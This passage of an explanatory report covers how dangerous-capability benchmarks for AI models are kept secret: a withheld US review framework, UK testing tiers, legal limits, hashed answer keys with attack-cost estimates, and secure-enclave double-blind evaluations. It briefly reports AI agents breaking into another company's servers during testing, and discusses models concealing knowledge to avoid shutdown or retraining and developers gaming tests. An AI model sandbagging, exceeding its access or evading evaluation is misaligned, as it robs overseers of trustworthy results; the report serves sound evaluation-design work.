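The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the programme.

### The lawsuit over its rules

The White House finished the framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it planned to give details only to participating companies, leaving other companies, researchers and allied governments to guess at the contents. Emily Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that representatives of several large technology companies travelled to Washington on August 4 to go through the text.

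On August 7, Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four government bodies for the framework and for information on who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or for the threshold at which a model counts as covered. It sued the four bodies on September 1.

The first reply ran to 132 pages, and officials had blacked out nearly all of them. The pages disclosed little beyond the names of two officials (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In September the two sides reached an agreement about the records, but the government then declined to produce the key ones (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

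The refusal came on October 30, with a list of what the government was keeping back. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the list contains:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31
- a seven-page draft executive order, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

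The government claimed that it could withhold these records under a law on sharing cybersecurity information and to protect national security, commercial confidentiality, and the privacy of presidential advice and internal deliberation. It also claimed that it could not separate out any passage for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

The grounds for withholding the framework include the national security exemption, which applies only to information that officials have properly classified. But in August an unnamed White House official, explaining why the public would not see the framework, told reporters that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which suggests that it was not classified then. Officials may have classified the text afterwards, which American rules permit under certain conditions. A judge can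 read the document in private to determine whether they had good reason to classify it.

### How much secrecy the programme needs

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test questions. A realistic test of hacking ability might use a software flaw that the NSA knows about and the software's maker does not, and anyone who read the question could exploit it. The exact threshold is worth hiding too, because a developer who knew it could aim just below it. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports another argument for secrecy, that the framework was still evolving, but the government could deal with this by dating each version.

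It is harder to decide whether the government should publish the names of the trusted partners. It took them from confidential customer lists, and thieves could use a published list to find out which banks or power companies had an unreleased model worth stealing. But early access is valuable, and officials could give it to their friends if nobody outside can see who receives it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies before. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners, and the number from each industry, would expose some favouritism without giving thieves a list of targets.

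Secrecy about the procedure is the hardest to defend. Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and that a company left out cannot learn why. The secrecy also affects outside evaluators. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's servers. Evaluators who now want to test for such behaviour cannot find out whether the government already does, so they may duplicate its work or skip the test because they wrongly assume someone else runs it.

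Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The government could keep its questions and threshold secret, and publish how a company applies, how long a decision takes, what happens to the company's data and how to appeal. The same division between content and design suits private benchmarks on dangerous subjects. An open letter described by TNW calls for much the same openness from the government, on the ground that it has a basic duty to share how it reviews models.

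Even if the procedure were published, someone outside the NSA would have to read the questions to judge whether the classified test is any good. Congressional staff with security clearances or a panel of cleared university specialists could read them and publish an opinion on the test's quality without describing its contents.

### Britain's institute and the models it may not get

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes much more about its methods. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from before February 2025, describes four ways of testing. In automated tests, a model answers short questions or attempts longer tasks, and another AI model marks the replies using experts' grading notes. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and has to complete a task such as finding hidden text on a target computer. Specialists also question models by hand, and some studies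 compare people helped by an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

The institute arranges these methods in tiers, starting with automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If these show a worrying rise in ability, staff spend another week or two trying to draw out more, and specialists do some questioning. If that raises further concern, experts test the model fully, which can take several weeks. Testing in tiers saves money, but a dangerous model that scores poorly on the quick tests may never reach the thorough ones. The institute acknowledges it doesn't yet know how well results in one tier predict results in the next.

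The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, its testing software, for others to use. It withholds its questions on dangerous subjects and the detailed scenarios behind them, which often rely on sensitive information about attackers and their methods. It also warns readers not to draw strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and says the science is too young for a test to certify a model as safe. Critics can argue with all of this, which they could not do with the American framework, even though both governments have similar reasons for hiding their questions.

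The institute relies on companies' cooperation to get models to test, so openness about methods does not guarantee it access. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported, citing Politico, that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation by publication.

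British testers can still use a model through its public API after release. By then the developer has added its safeguards, the public already has the model, and a warning comes too late to delay the release. Kimi K3 was easier for the institute to test in this respect because its developer published the weights. The unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) include whether the secret framework itself prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

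### Images of child sexual abuse

Benchmark makers may write whatever test items they like about most hazardous material, and must decide whom to trust with them. Images of child sexual abuse are an exception, because it is a crime to possess the test files or to generate a new image to find out whether a model can produce one.

British law treats a realistic computer-generated indecent image of a child much like a photograph, and generating one counts as making it. An exception covers work to prevent or detect crime, and police and prosecutors have published a memorandum on how they apply it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images and has them removed, relies on this memorandum. For a long time no such arrangement covered AI developers, who risked prosecution if they checked whether their own models would produce the images.

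In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this. It would let ministers authorise particular AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this ability, under conditions that protect the staff and keep the material secure. A university group or foreign evaluator, whatever its motives, would need its own authorisation before starting, or the ordinary offences would apply.

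American federal law has no comparable scheme of authorised testers. It is a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that look like a real child. There is a defence for anyone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but it was not meant for a testing programme that might produce hundreds. The police may hold such images for their work, as may the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives online companies' reports of them.

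Everyone else has to test without the images. A developer can compare its training data with lists of digital fingerprints of known images. It can disconnect the image generator and check whether the filter would have blocked a written request. To find out whether a model recognises such images, it can lend the model to an organisation that lawfully holds them and receive only a total score. These methods miss some failures. For example, a filter that blocks every request on a test list may still let through one that nobody thought to include.

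### Nuclear secrets

American law on nuclear weapons can make a test question secret even if its author never had access to classified information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The government interprets this to cover information that a private person works out alone. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so the courts never settled how broadly the Act applies.

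A physicist who writes a very good question about nuclear weapon design at home may have created something she cannot lawfully send to anyone. Only staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration and its laboratories, and others with the right clearance and a need to know, can test models on such questions. They must use computers approved for the purpose, so they cannot send the questions through a commercial API.

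An outside benchmark maker can still work with a government without seeing its secrets. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration built a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons this way in 2025. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic wrote artificial conversations to match. A benchmark maker could similarly write questions about published topics such as reactor safety, then ask the government to run the secret questions and report whether the two sets of scores agree.

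### Export controls

Export controls restrict who may receive certain goods and technical knowledge. Under American rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Boston can count as an export to that colleague's country. Citizens and permanent residents can generally work on such technology together, but work involving other colleagues may require a licence. Britain and the EU also control transfers of technical knowledge across their borders.

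The American rules exempt published information and research results that the researchers are free to publish. If a private test item restates facts from a journal, those facts remain exempt even though the item is secret. An item based on a specialist's unpublished experience may not be exempt, and such items are often the best because a model cannot have read the answer anywhere. The developers of a private test therefore have at least as much reason to take legal advice as WMDP's developers had.

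Export controls may also cover a model's outputs. Just Security points out that most debate has concerned chips and model weights, while the answers users get from a model have received little attention. A foreign adversary that can query a model does not need its weights to get answers from it. An evaluator may therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to guard the models' answers as closely as the answer key.

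The order against Anthropic in June showed that the model being tested can also become a controlled item, with almost no notice. An evaluator with foreign staff could have lost access halfway through a test. A university group that wants a researcher in Nairobi to review its benchmark items should record the source of each fact as it writes them, so that it can send her the items based on published work at once and apply for a licence for any others that need one.

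## Publishing questions while hiding the answers

The arrangements described so far need an organisation to hold the answer key and mark the replies. That organisation can turn applicants away, run short of staff or stop publishing on a government's orders. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a test that anyone can mark without the key. The test's maker publishes the questions in plain text and the answers in a scrambled form that lets people check a guess but not read the answer. The idea comes from the way websites store passwords.

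### How a hash hides an answer

A hash function is a calculation that turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter changes most of it. NIST's glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function* compares a hash to a fingerprint. With a cryptographic hash function, it must be practically impossible to find a text that produces a given hash, or two texts that produce the same one.

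Reversing a hash is hard because the calculation mixes every part of the text together over many rounds and discards information. Nobody knows a shortcut for reversing a good hash function, so an attacker can only guess a text, hash it and check whether the result matches.

A hashmark, Bricman's name for his kind of test, contains a hash of each answer instead of the answer, just as a well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password. When a visitor logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the two hashes. An evaluator likewise hashes the model's reply and compares the result with the published hash. If they differ, the evaluator learns only that this reply was wrong.

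Password thieves can save time by hashing millions of common passwords once and looking up every stolen hash in the resulting table. Websites prevent this by adding a different piece of text, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. Bricman uses the question as the salt. "Quartz" therefore has one hash as the answer to one question and a different hash as the answer to another, so an attacker has to compute new hashes for each question. But the salt is public, so it doesn't slow an attack on a single question.

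### From the experts to the public

Several experts write a hashmark, and an auditor assembles it without seeing any answers. With five geologists and a harmless test about minerals, the work would go like this:

1. Each geologist writes questions and answers, hashes each answer with its question as the salt, and sends the auditor the questions and hashes.
2. The auditor sends each geologist the other four's questions, without the hashes. The geologists answer the ones they can, hash their answers and send those back.
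3. The auditor discards questions that too few geologists answered, and then those on which the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

If four geologists submit the same hash, the auditor knows that they gave the same answer, but not what it was. Requiring experts to agree is a good check on an answer key because they reach their answers separately, but it may eliminate most of the questions. If two reviewers each answered 22.1% of the questions correctly, the average score for virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and their results were independent, both would be right on about 5% of the questions. Experts can also make the same mistake, and after publication an outsider cannot tell whether a question is hard or the answer in the key is wrong.

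When a benchmark's questions are public, anyone can put them to a model and mark its replies without asking permission or signing a contract. Sending the questions to a developer's servers also reveals nothing new.

### How long a guessing attack takes

Attackers can download the hashmark too, and hash as many guesses as they like. Bricman therefore recommends Argon2id, a hash function that is deliberately slow and needs a lot of memory. With his setting of 128 passes over 100 MiB of memory, one processor core manages about one hash a minute. An evaluator with 300 replies to mark needs five hours on one core. An attacker may need thousands of guesses for a single question:

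| What the attacker tries | Guesses | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every option in a four-option question | 4 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| A capable model's 100 best guesses | 100 | 100 minutes | 1 minute |
| A list of possible answers, such as chemical names | 50,000 | 35 days | 50 minutes |
| Every string of eight letters | 209 billion | 397,000 years | 397 years |

Trying every possible string would take too long, but real answers are seldom random, so an attacker can try only the likely ones. Working through the list of 50,000 candidate answers takes about 833 hours of processor time, which would cost about $42 at a cloud price of five cents per core-hour.

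These times may be too long. The version of *Hashmarks* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the same rate of one hash a minute for 32 passes, a quarter of the work. *RFC 9106*, the Argon2 specification by Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, gives an example in which two ordinary cores process 1 GiB of memory in half a second. If that means a single pass, Bricman's setting takes one core about 12 seconds per hash, and the list of 50,000 would take a week instead of 35 days.

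Special hardware helps attackers somewhat. *Qatsi* (2025), a proposal for generating passwords, measured 2.27 seconds for one demanding Argon2id calculation on a laptop and estimated 0.63 seconds for the same calculation run alone on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. An 80-gigabyte chip can hold more than 700 calculations at once at Bricman's memory setting, but running them together would slow each one. The password-guessing program hashcat has supported Argon2 since version 7.0.0, so attackers would need to write little software.

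A maker can make the hash slower still, but this does little to protect answers that are easy to guess. Tippe and Berner (2025), in *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software*, simulated an attacker with $1 to spend on each of 16 million leaked passwords. The attacker recovered 99.8% of them with a fast hash and 96.9% with Argon2 set to use 2 GiB of memory. The simulation based its costs on cryptocurrency mining, which favours the attacker. But by the study's measure of password strength, a typical password would take over three million guesses, nearly 70 times as many as the list of 50,000.

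A capable model shortens the search by ranking the candidates. If the right answer is among its first 100 guesses, the attacker needs at most 100 minutes on one core. Bricman foresaw this and acknowledged that his only defences were the slow hash and the salt.

### Short, exact and obscure answers

Answers have to be exact because a hash cannot show that two texts mean the same thing. One geologist may answer that the gemstone peridot consists of "olivine" and another that it consists of "forsterite". Both answers are defensible, but their hashes don't match. Bricman suggests asking for standard names, or for a chemical's structure in a standard notation. The maker could also publish formatting rules, such as using only lower case. Even then, an almost correct answer scores zero.

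One advantage of that harsh marking is that it hinders anyone trying to train a model to find the answers. Near misses earn no credit, so the training gets little feedback until the model gets an answer exactly right.

Answers also have to be hard to guess, which rules out multiple choice. If WMDP had published its 1,273 four-option biology questions with hashed answers, one core could have recovered the whole key in three and a half days. Hashing the answers to ten such questions together would give about a million combinations, which would take one core two years to search. But 1,000 cores would need only 17 hours, and a model that got nine of the ten right would get no credit.

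These conditions are hard to satisfy together. Several experts must know the answer, but an attacker with a good list of possible answers must not be able to guess it. Much dangerous knowledge also doesn't fit into a short phrase. The university group's items are about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and a good answer may take a paragraph. If the group rewrote them so that the answers were names of chemicals, it would be testing memory instead of fault-finding.

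### What the questions give away

A hashmark's questions are public, so the maker still has to assess each one for harm. Even a question that contains no secret can point attackers towards a subject. Bricman cites a report that al-Qaeda began working on biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. Hiding the answers may also attract people who enjoy breaking codes.

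Bricman suggests hiding the dangerous questions among many less dangerous ones, so that attackers waste effort. This makes the score harder to interpret. If only 30 of 300 questions matter, a model that scores 90% could have missed all 30, and a model that scores 10% could have answered only those 30 correctly. Bricman considers both cases very unlikely, but less extreme versions are not. The benchmark's maker also cannot publish a separate score for the 30 questions without revealing which they are.

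He also considers releasing the questions in stages, with the answers to one batch forming the key that unlocks the next. Fewer people would see the later questions, but a single mistake could end the test. A model that gets each question right nine times out of ten has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right.

Public questions also make the test easy to game, which is why Truong and colleagues would hide them as well as the answers. Hashing the answers makes the key harder to misuse but does almost nothing to prevent gaming.

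### Concealed knowledge and false reports

A model may know an answer but give a different one because its training rewarded replies that people liked over true ones. Bricman also raises the more speculative possibility that a model will hide dangerous knowledge because it expects its developer to change it or shut it down. His method does not protect against either problem, and neither does a test with a secret key.

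A developer can also lie about its score. Outsiders can repeat the test on a released model, but not on one that only the developer can use. The developer cannot safely publish the model's replies as proof, because anyone could hash them and see which ones are right.

Publishing a model's reasoning is also risky. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a science benchmark with restricted access. The researchers tried to store only hashes of its questions, but a check before publication found 5,669 matches with the question text, in 198 files, because the model had repeated the questions while reasoning. They decided to publish the results derived from these files but share the files only on the benchmark's access terms. An evaluator using a hashmark would have to restrict access to the model's replies in a similar way.

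### What other makers have done since

Bricman planned to circulate trial hashmarks within weeks of his paper. His company, Straumli AI, later said it was using the method, but no public hashmark on a dangerous subject seems to have followed. Other benchmark makers have preferred encryption, which scrambles a text so that anyone with the right key can recover it. Encryption works for answers of any length, but people without the key cannot use the encrypted answers to mark their own attempts.

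*First Proof* (2026) posted encrypted answers to ten research questions in mathematics and set their release for February 13, 2026. Until then, anyone could try the questions on a model. This works well for harmless subjects, where the answers need to stay secret only until people have run the test.

*QuArch* (2025), a test of knowledge about computer design, keeps its solutions encrypted on the user's disk, and its marking program decrypts them only in the computer's memory. Users must agree not to send the solutions to any AI service that might train on them. These measures should stop the answers from getting into training data by accident, but they would not protect a dangerous answer key, because a determined user could probably extract the decrypted solutions.

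The closest successor to the hashmark uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) publishes the problems and has developers submit proofs that their answers are correct. Anyone can check the proofs without learning the answers, so a developer can no longer simply invent a score. But a proof that an answer is correct doesn't by itself show that a model found it. Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs might one day also establish which model produced the replies.

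Zhao and colleagues tried their method on two kinds of mathematical puzzle. In one, the solver must find true and false values that make a logical formula true, and a computer can check a solution without an answer key. But no formula defines the right answer to a question about a failed laboratory procedure. A developer could instead prove that its answer matches a published hash, though attackers could then test guesses against the hash, as before. Google DeepMind's trial avoided this problem by using protected hardware to hide the questions as well.

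Argon2 offers a simpler fix, because it can mix a secret key into each hash. If the maker keeps that key private, attackers cannot test guesses on their own computers. But evaluators can't mark replies on their own computers either. They have to send the replies to the maker, which is the dependence that Bricman wanted to remove.

### How stronger models have changed its value

Hashmarks protect answers best when models are bad at guessing them, and models have become much better at guessing. Suppose an attacker targets a 300-question hashmark with one of the freely downloadable models that Reflection AI tested. If the model's first guess is right on half the questions, roughly as in SecureBio's test on human pathogens, one core can confirm those 150 answers in five hours. Trying 100 guesses on each of the other questions takes at most another 250 hours of processor time, costing about $13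 at five cents an hour.

Bricman replies that an attacker whose model ranks the right answer highly already has some of the knowledge. He wants to make the attack unattractive and doesn't claim to make it impossible. The reply is partly convincing, since a hashmark adds little for someone whose model is nearly always right. But an attacker whose model is right half the time could use the hashes to find out which half for a few dollars, which would otherwise require experts or experiments.

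A maker also cannot withdraw a hash once people have copied it, so the answer has to stay hard for every later model to work out. A question that today's best model can't answer may be easy for a free one in two years. Hashmarks are now a poor choice for seriously dangerous answers. They still make sense where a leaked key would do little harm and the maker mainly wants to let anyone mark a model without publishing the answers in plain text.

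Hashing also lets the university group prove that it never changed its answer key. The group should hash all 300 answers together with a long random number and keep the number secret, so that nobody can use the hash to test guesses. It can later show the file and the number to an auditor, who can check that they produce the same hash.

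## Running a test so that neither side sees the other's material

A hash lets the university group prove it never changed its answers, but doesn't keep its questions private during a test. The group has 100 held-out items that no developer should see, but the closed model it wants to test runs on a developer's computers. To run the test, either one side sends its secret material to the other, or both send theirs to a place that neither can look into.

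### Who bears the risk

If the group sends its questions through the developer's API, it bears the risk, because it cannot verify a promise not to log them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, by Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne, adds that it is unclear whether developers make this promise for outside evaluations. To limit their exposure, the makers of ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions, which they accepted might leak, and kept their fully private set away from commercial APIs.

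If the developer gives the group the model's weights instead, the developer bears the risk. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the thief can remove its safeguards with further training. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells computing inside secure enclaves, warns that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. A competitor who learns that a model fills 140 gigabytes can work out that it has about 70 billion parameters, assuming the common two bytes per parameter.

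Both sides could also send their material to a neutral intermediary, such as a government laboratory, which would run the test and report the score. This needs no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to agree on an intermediary they trust.

| Arrangement | Who else could copy the questions | Who else could copy the weights | What protects the secrets |
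|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API, with a no-logging promise | The developer | Nobody | The developer's word |
| Weights sent to the evaluator | Nobody | The evaluator | A contract and the evaluator's security |
| Neutral intermediary | The intermediary | The intermediary | The intermediary's honesty and security |
| Secure enclave | Nobody, if the hardware and software work | Nobody, if the hardware and software work | The chip's maker, the computer's owner and checks on the software |

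OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, develops PySyft, a program that lets organisations run calculations on data without sharing it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that in every earlier AI evaluation, either the developer or the evaluator risked exposing its secrets. That overlooks tests of open-weight models, which put neither side's secrets at risk.

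### The argument for mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*ₑ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap (*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅). Let *P*ₑ be what the evaluator wants to hide and *R*ₘ what the owner needs to know. There is a mutual privacy problem if these two sets also overlap (*P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅).

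Developers want to hide their models' weights, internal structure, training methods and safeguards, but evaluators need to know which version they are testing. To test dangerous abilities, they usually also need a version without safeguards. Some evaluators also want the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which make scores more precise but can help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model.

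The second overlap is less obvious, because a developer doesn't need the questions. But it does need assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed test, particularly if the evaluator has a model that will answer anything. The simplest way is to watch the test, which would reveal the questions. On a hazardous subject, it is reasonable both for the evaluator to keep the questions private and for the developer to want oversight. An evaluator alone with an unguarded model could ask it for help with a weapon without the developer knowing. A fixed program that sends only the agreed number of questions would limit this risk, and a trusted specialist could read the questions beforehand on the developer's behalf.

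Developers can also exploit knowledge of how a test works. Volkswagen's cars contained software that detected the American emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, then changed how the emission controls worked. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the company could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the test. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it would not need to detect one. It could supply a specially prepared version of the model even if the questions were hidden.

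Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators are in a weak position because most outside tests are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. They also warn that a badly written law requiring outside tests could shift the advantage to evaluators and put the developer's model weights at risk.

One objection is that developers can improve a test if they see it. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the methods. The paper argues that evaluators could get much of this benefit from better access to the model, even if they sometimes have to rediscover what its developer already knows. The university group can also start by running its 60 published samples with the developer watching. If the developer gets a much higher score from the same model,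 the group's set-up is probably at fault, and they can fix it before anyone uses the private items.

Another objection is that the public should be able to scrutinise evaluators' work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could assess the evaluators instead.

### How a secure enclave hides data

Anyone who rents a computer normally has to trust its owner not to read whatever is in the computer's memory, and not to run a different program from the one requested and send back invented results.

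Ordinary encryption doesn't solve the first problem, because the computer has to decrypt a file to use it, which leaves a readable copy in memory. In a secure enclave, the processor creates a temporary key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. The processor uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory, and decrypts it only inside the chip. An administrator who copies the memory should get only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it saves to disk.

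Large AI models run mainly on graphics chips (GPUs), so a protected processor was not enough to test them at a practical speed. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

### How a user knows what is running

A technique called attestation lets users detect whether the owner is running a different program. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before handing over control, from the lowest-level software up to the program that runs the test. The chip signs a report containing these hashes. If someone has changed even one line of the program, its hash will not match the one users expect.

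Two more details prevent the use of old or borrowed reports. Each user sends the enclave a fresh random number, which the report must include, so nobody can pass off last month's report as today's. The enclave also creates a new pair of encryption keys and puts the public key in the report. The university group can then encrypt its questions with that key so that only that enclave can read them.

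A hash is useful only if the group knows which program it belongs to. With reproducible builds, the software's makers publish the source code and instructions that always produce a bit-for-bit identical file, so anyone can build it and compare the hash. The group doesn't have to do this itself. Trask and colleagues, who developed the method for AI evaluation, point out that a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substituted program.

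The chip's lowest-level software is secret, so users have to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and his co-authors find this tolerable because every customer gets the same software, so a computer's owner cannot alter it to target one victim. That is reasonable, but it also means that a flaw in the software affects everyone at once.

Attestation proves which program is running, but a program that emails every question to the developer could also pass the check, so the users still have to read the code. They also need a version of the operating system that doesn't support remote login, keyboards or screens, because an administrator could otherwise log in after the check and make changes.

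### Approving code that neither side can fully read

An enclave protects its users from the computer's owner, but an AI test has two users who also need protection from each other. Computer scientists illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs which is larger and deletes them. Each millionaire checks the hash of the program in the enclave before sending it a balance.

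This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. A developer's code for running its model, however, may contain trade secrets, and an evaluator's marking code may show what the test rewards. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out passages of its code under strict conditions. Even a secret program consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which public software libraries provide. The parties agree on a list of operations that cannot send data anywhere, and software in the enclave confirms that the blacked-out passages use only those operations.

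The result still has to leave the enclave, and a dishonest developer's hidden code could in theory disguise part of a question as a result. The university group can limit this by giving the developer only a whole-number percentage. Such a score has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits, which is less information than two random letters carry. The model's full replies could contain entire questions, so they should go only to the evaluator.

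The developer, in turn, worries that the evaluator's hidden code will pack pieces of the weights into the replies. A thousand replies of 2,000 characters come to about 2 megabytes, while the weights of a large model take up many gigabytes. Capping the length and number of replies would therefore make it impractical to steal a whole model this way.

### The seven steps

With PySyft handling submissions and approvals, a test goes like this:

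1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and marking code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its material, such as a dummy model or some invented questions. The other uses it to write and try out code. They can skip this step if they use a standard interface.
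5. Each uploads its real material and code, with any blacked-out passages.
6. Each receives the other's code, along with confirmation that the hidden passages use only listed operations. Both must approve the code before it can run.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one party or both, as they agreed beforehand.

After the enclave shuts down, the evaluator still has to guard any replies it received.

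### A rehearsal with public material

OpenMined tried an earlier version of this procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The trial used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published in 2019, in place of one of Anthropic's own models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and used an H100.

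*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent most of the rest working out what to run and approving it. The team also considered the time each organisation needed to get internal permission an important measure, but gave no figure.

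The trial showed that the steps could work in sequence, but it could not show whether two organisations would trust the method with valuable secrets. The evaluator could also see the model's full internal structure, which a developer would not usually allow. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something like the padlock icon that web browsers used to show for a secure connection.

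### The pilot with Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had material to protect. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on prompts that no model had processed, taken from the reserve of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

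The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies, and the evaluators could not see the weights. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test of the same model with its own private prompts.

Neither the technical paper nor the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined give any scores. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) refers readers to the technical paper for the "findings", but that paper doesn't report how many prompts AVERI used or how often the model gave an unsafe reply. It also gives the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. So the pilot is evidence that the procedure can be carried out, but the public can't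 learn from it how safe Gemini is.

The missing scores also make the method harder to judge. A good check would have been to run some public AILuminate prompts through both the enclave and Google's ordinary service. Similar scores would have suggested that the model behaved normally inside the enclave.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

AVERI could not inspect all of the code, because that would have required Google to rewrite the software that runs Gemini using only open-source components. The team judged this too much work for the pilot. Some proprietary code therefore ran without anyone outside Google reading it or checking it against the list of permitted operations. Trask and colleagues disclose that AVERI knew and accepted this. It matters because the software that runs a model has to handle every question in readable form.

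The attestation was also weaker than the method requires. The enclave's operating system has public source code, and outsiders validate its build process. But each build needs private signing keys, so nobody without them can reproduce the exact file. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

In the pilot, Google owned the computers and was also the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide the questions. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to conspire to read a customer's data, and neither has much reason to. The pilot therefore protected the questions better against accidents than against deliberate cheating. An enclave keeps prompts out of the company's routine logs, but it protects less well against a company that controls the building, the attestation service and part of the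 code.

Physical access matters more than Trask and colleagues suggest when they write that even someone who inspected the memory could not recover the data. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and recovered keys that recent Intel processors use for attestation. On AMD processors, they recovered signing keys from software running inside the protected machine. An evaluator should therefore prefer computers that the developer doesn't own, though the attack doesn't suggest that Google did anything similar. The 2024 trial used a third company's cloud. A developer may object to sending its weights there, although in principle the enclave would protect them too.

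The paper describes no check that the weights in the enclave were the same as those Google's customers use. A developer could publish a hash of the weights for the enclave to confirm, but the service customers use would also have to attest to the same hash. Bucknall and colleagues think cryptographic proof of this kind may become possible in the longer term. Until then, they suggest at least giving each model version an identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works.

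Most accounts of the pilot also come from people with an interest in its success. OpenMined, for example, makes the software and lists Google among its early funders. A security team with no part in the project should examine the next trial and publish its own report.

### Computing costs and model size

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of an enclave below 5%, but they take this figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which sells the chips, and report no measurement from the pilot. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports that running benchmarks in a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves cost 2.2 times as much as running them on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as using a GPU. The two results are compatible because Nitro Enclaves cannot use a GPU.

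A short test is affordable even at the higher figure. If the university group's 100 questions cost $10 to run on a GPU, they would cost $217 at 21.7 times the price. The difference matters much more for tests in which a model works on a task for days.

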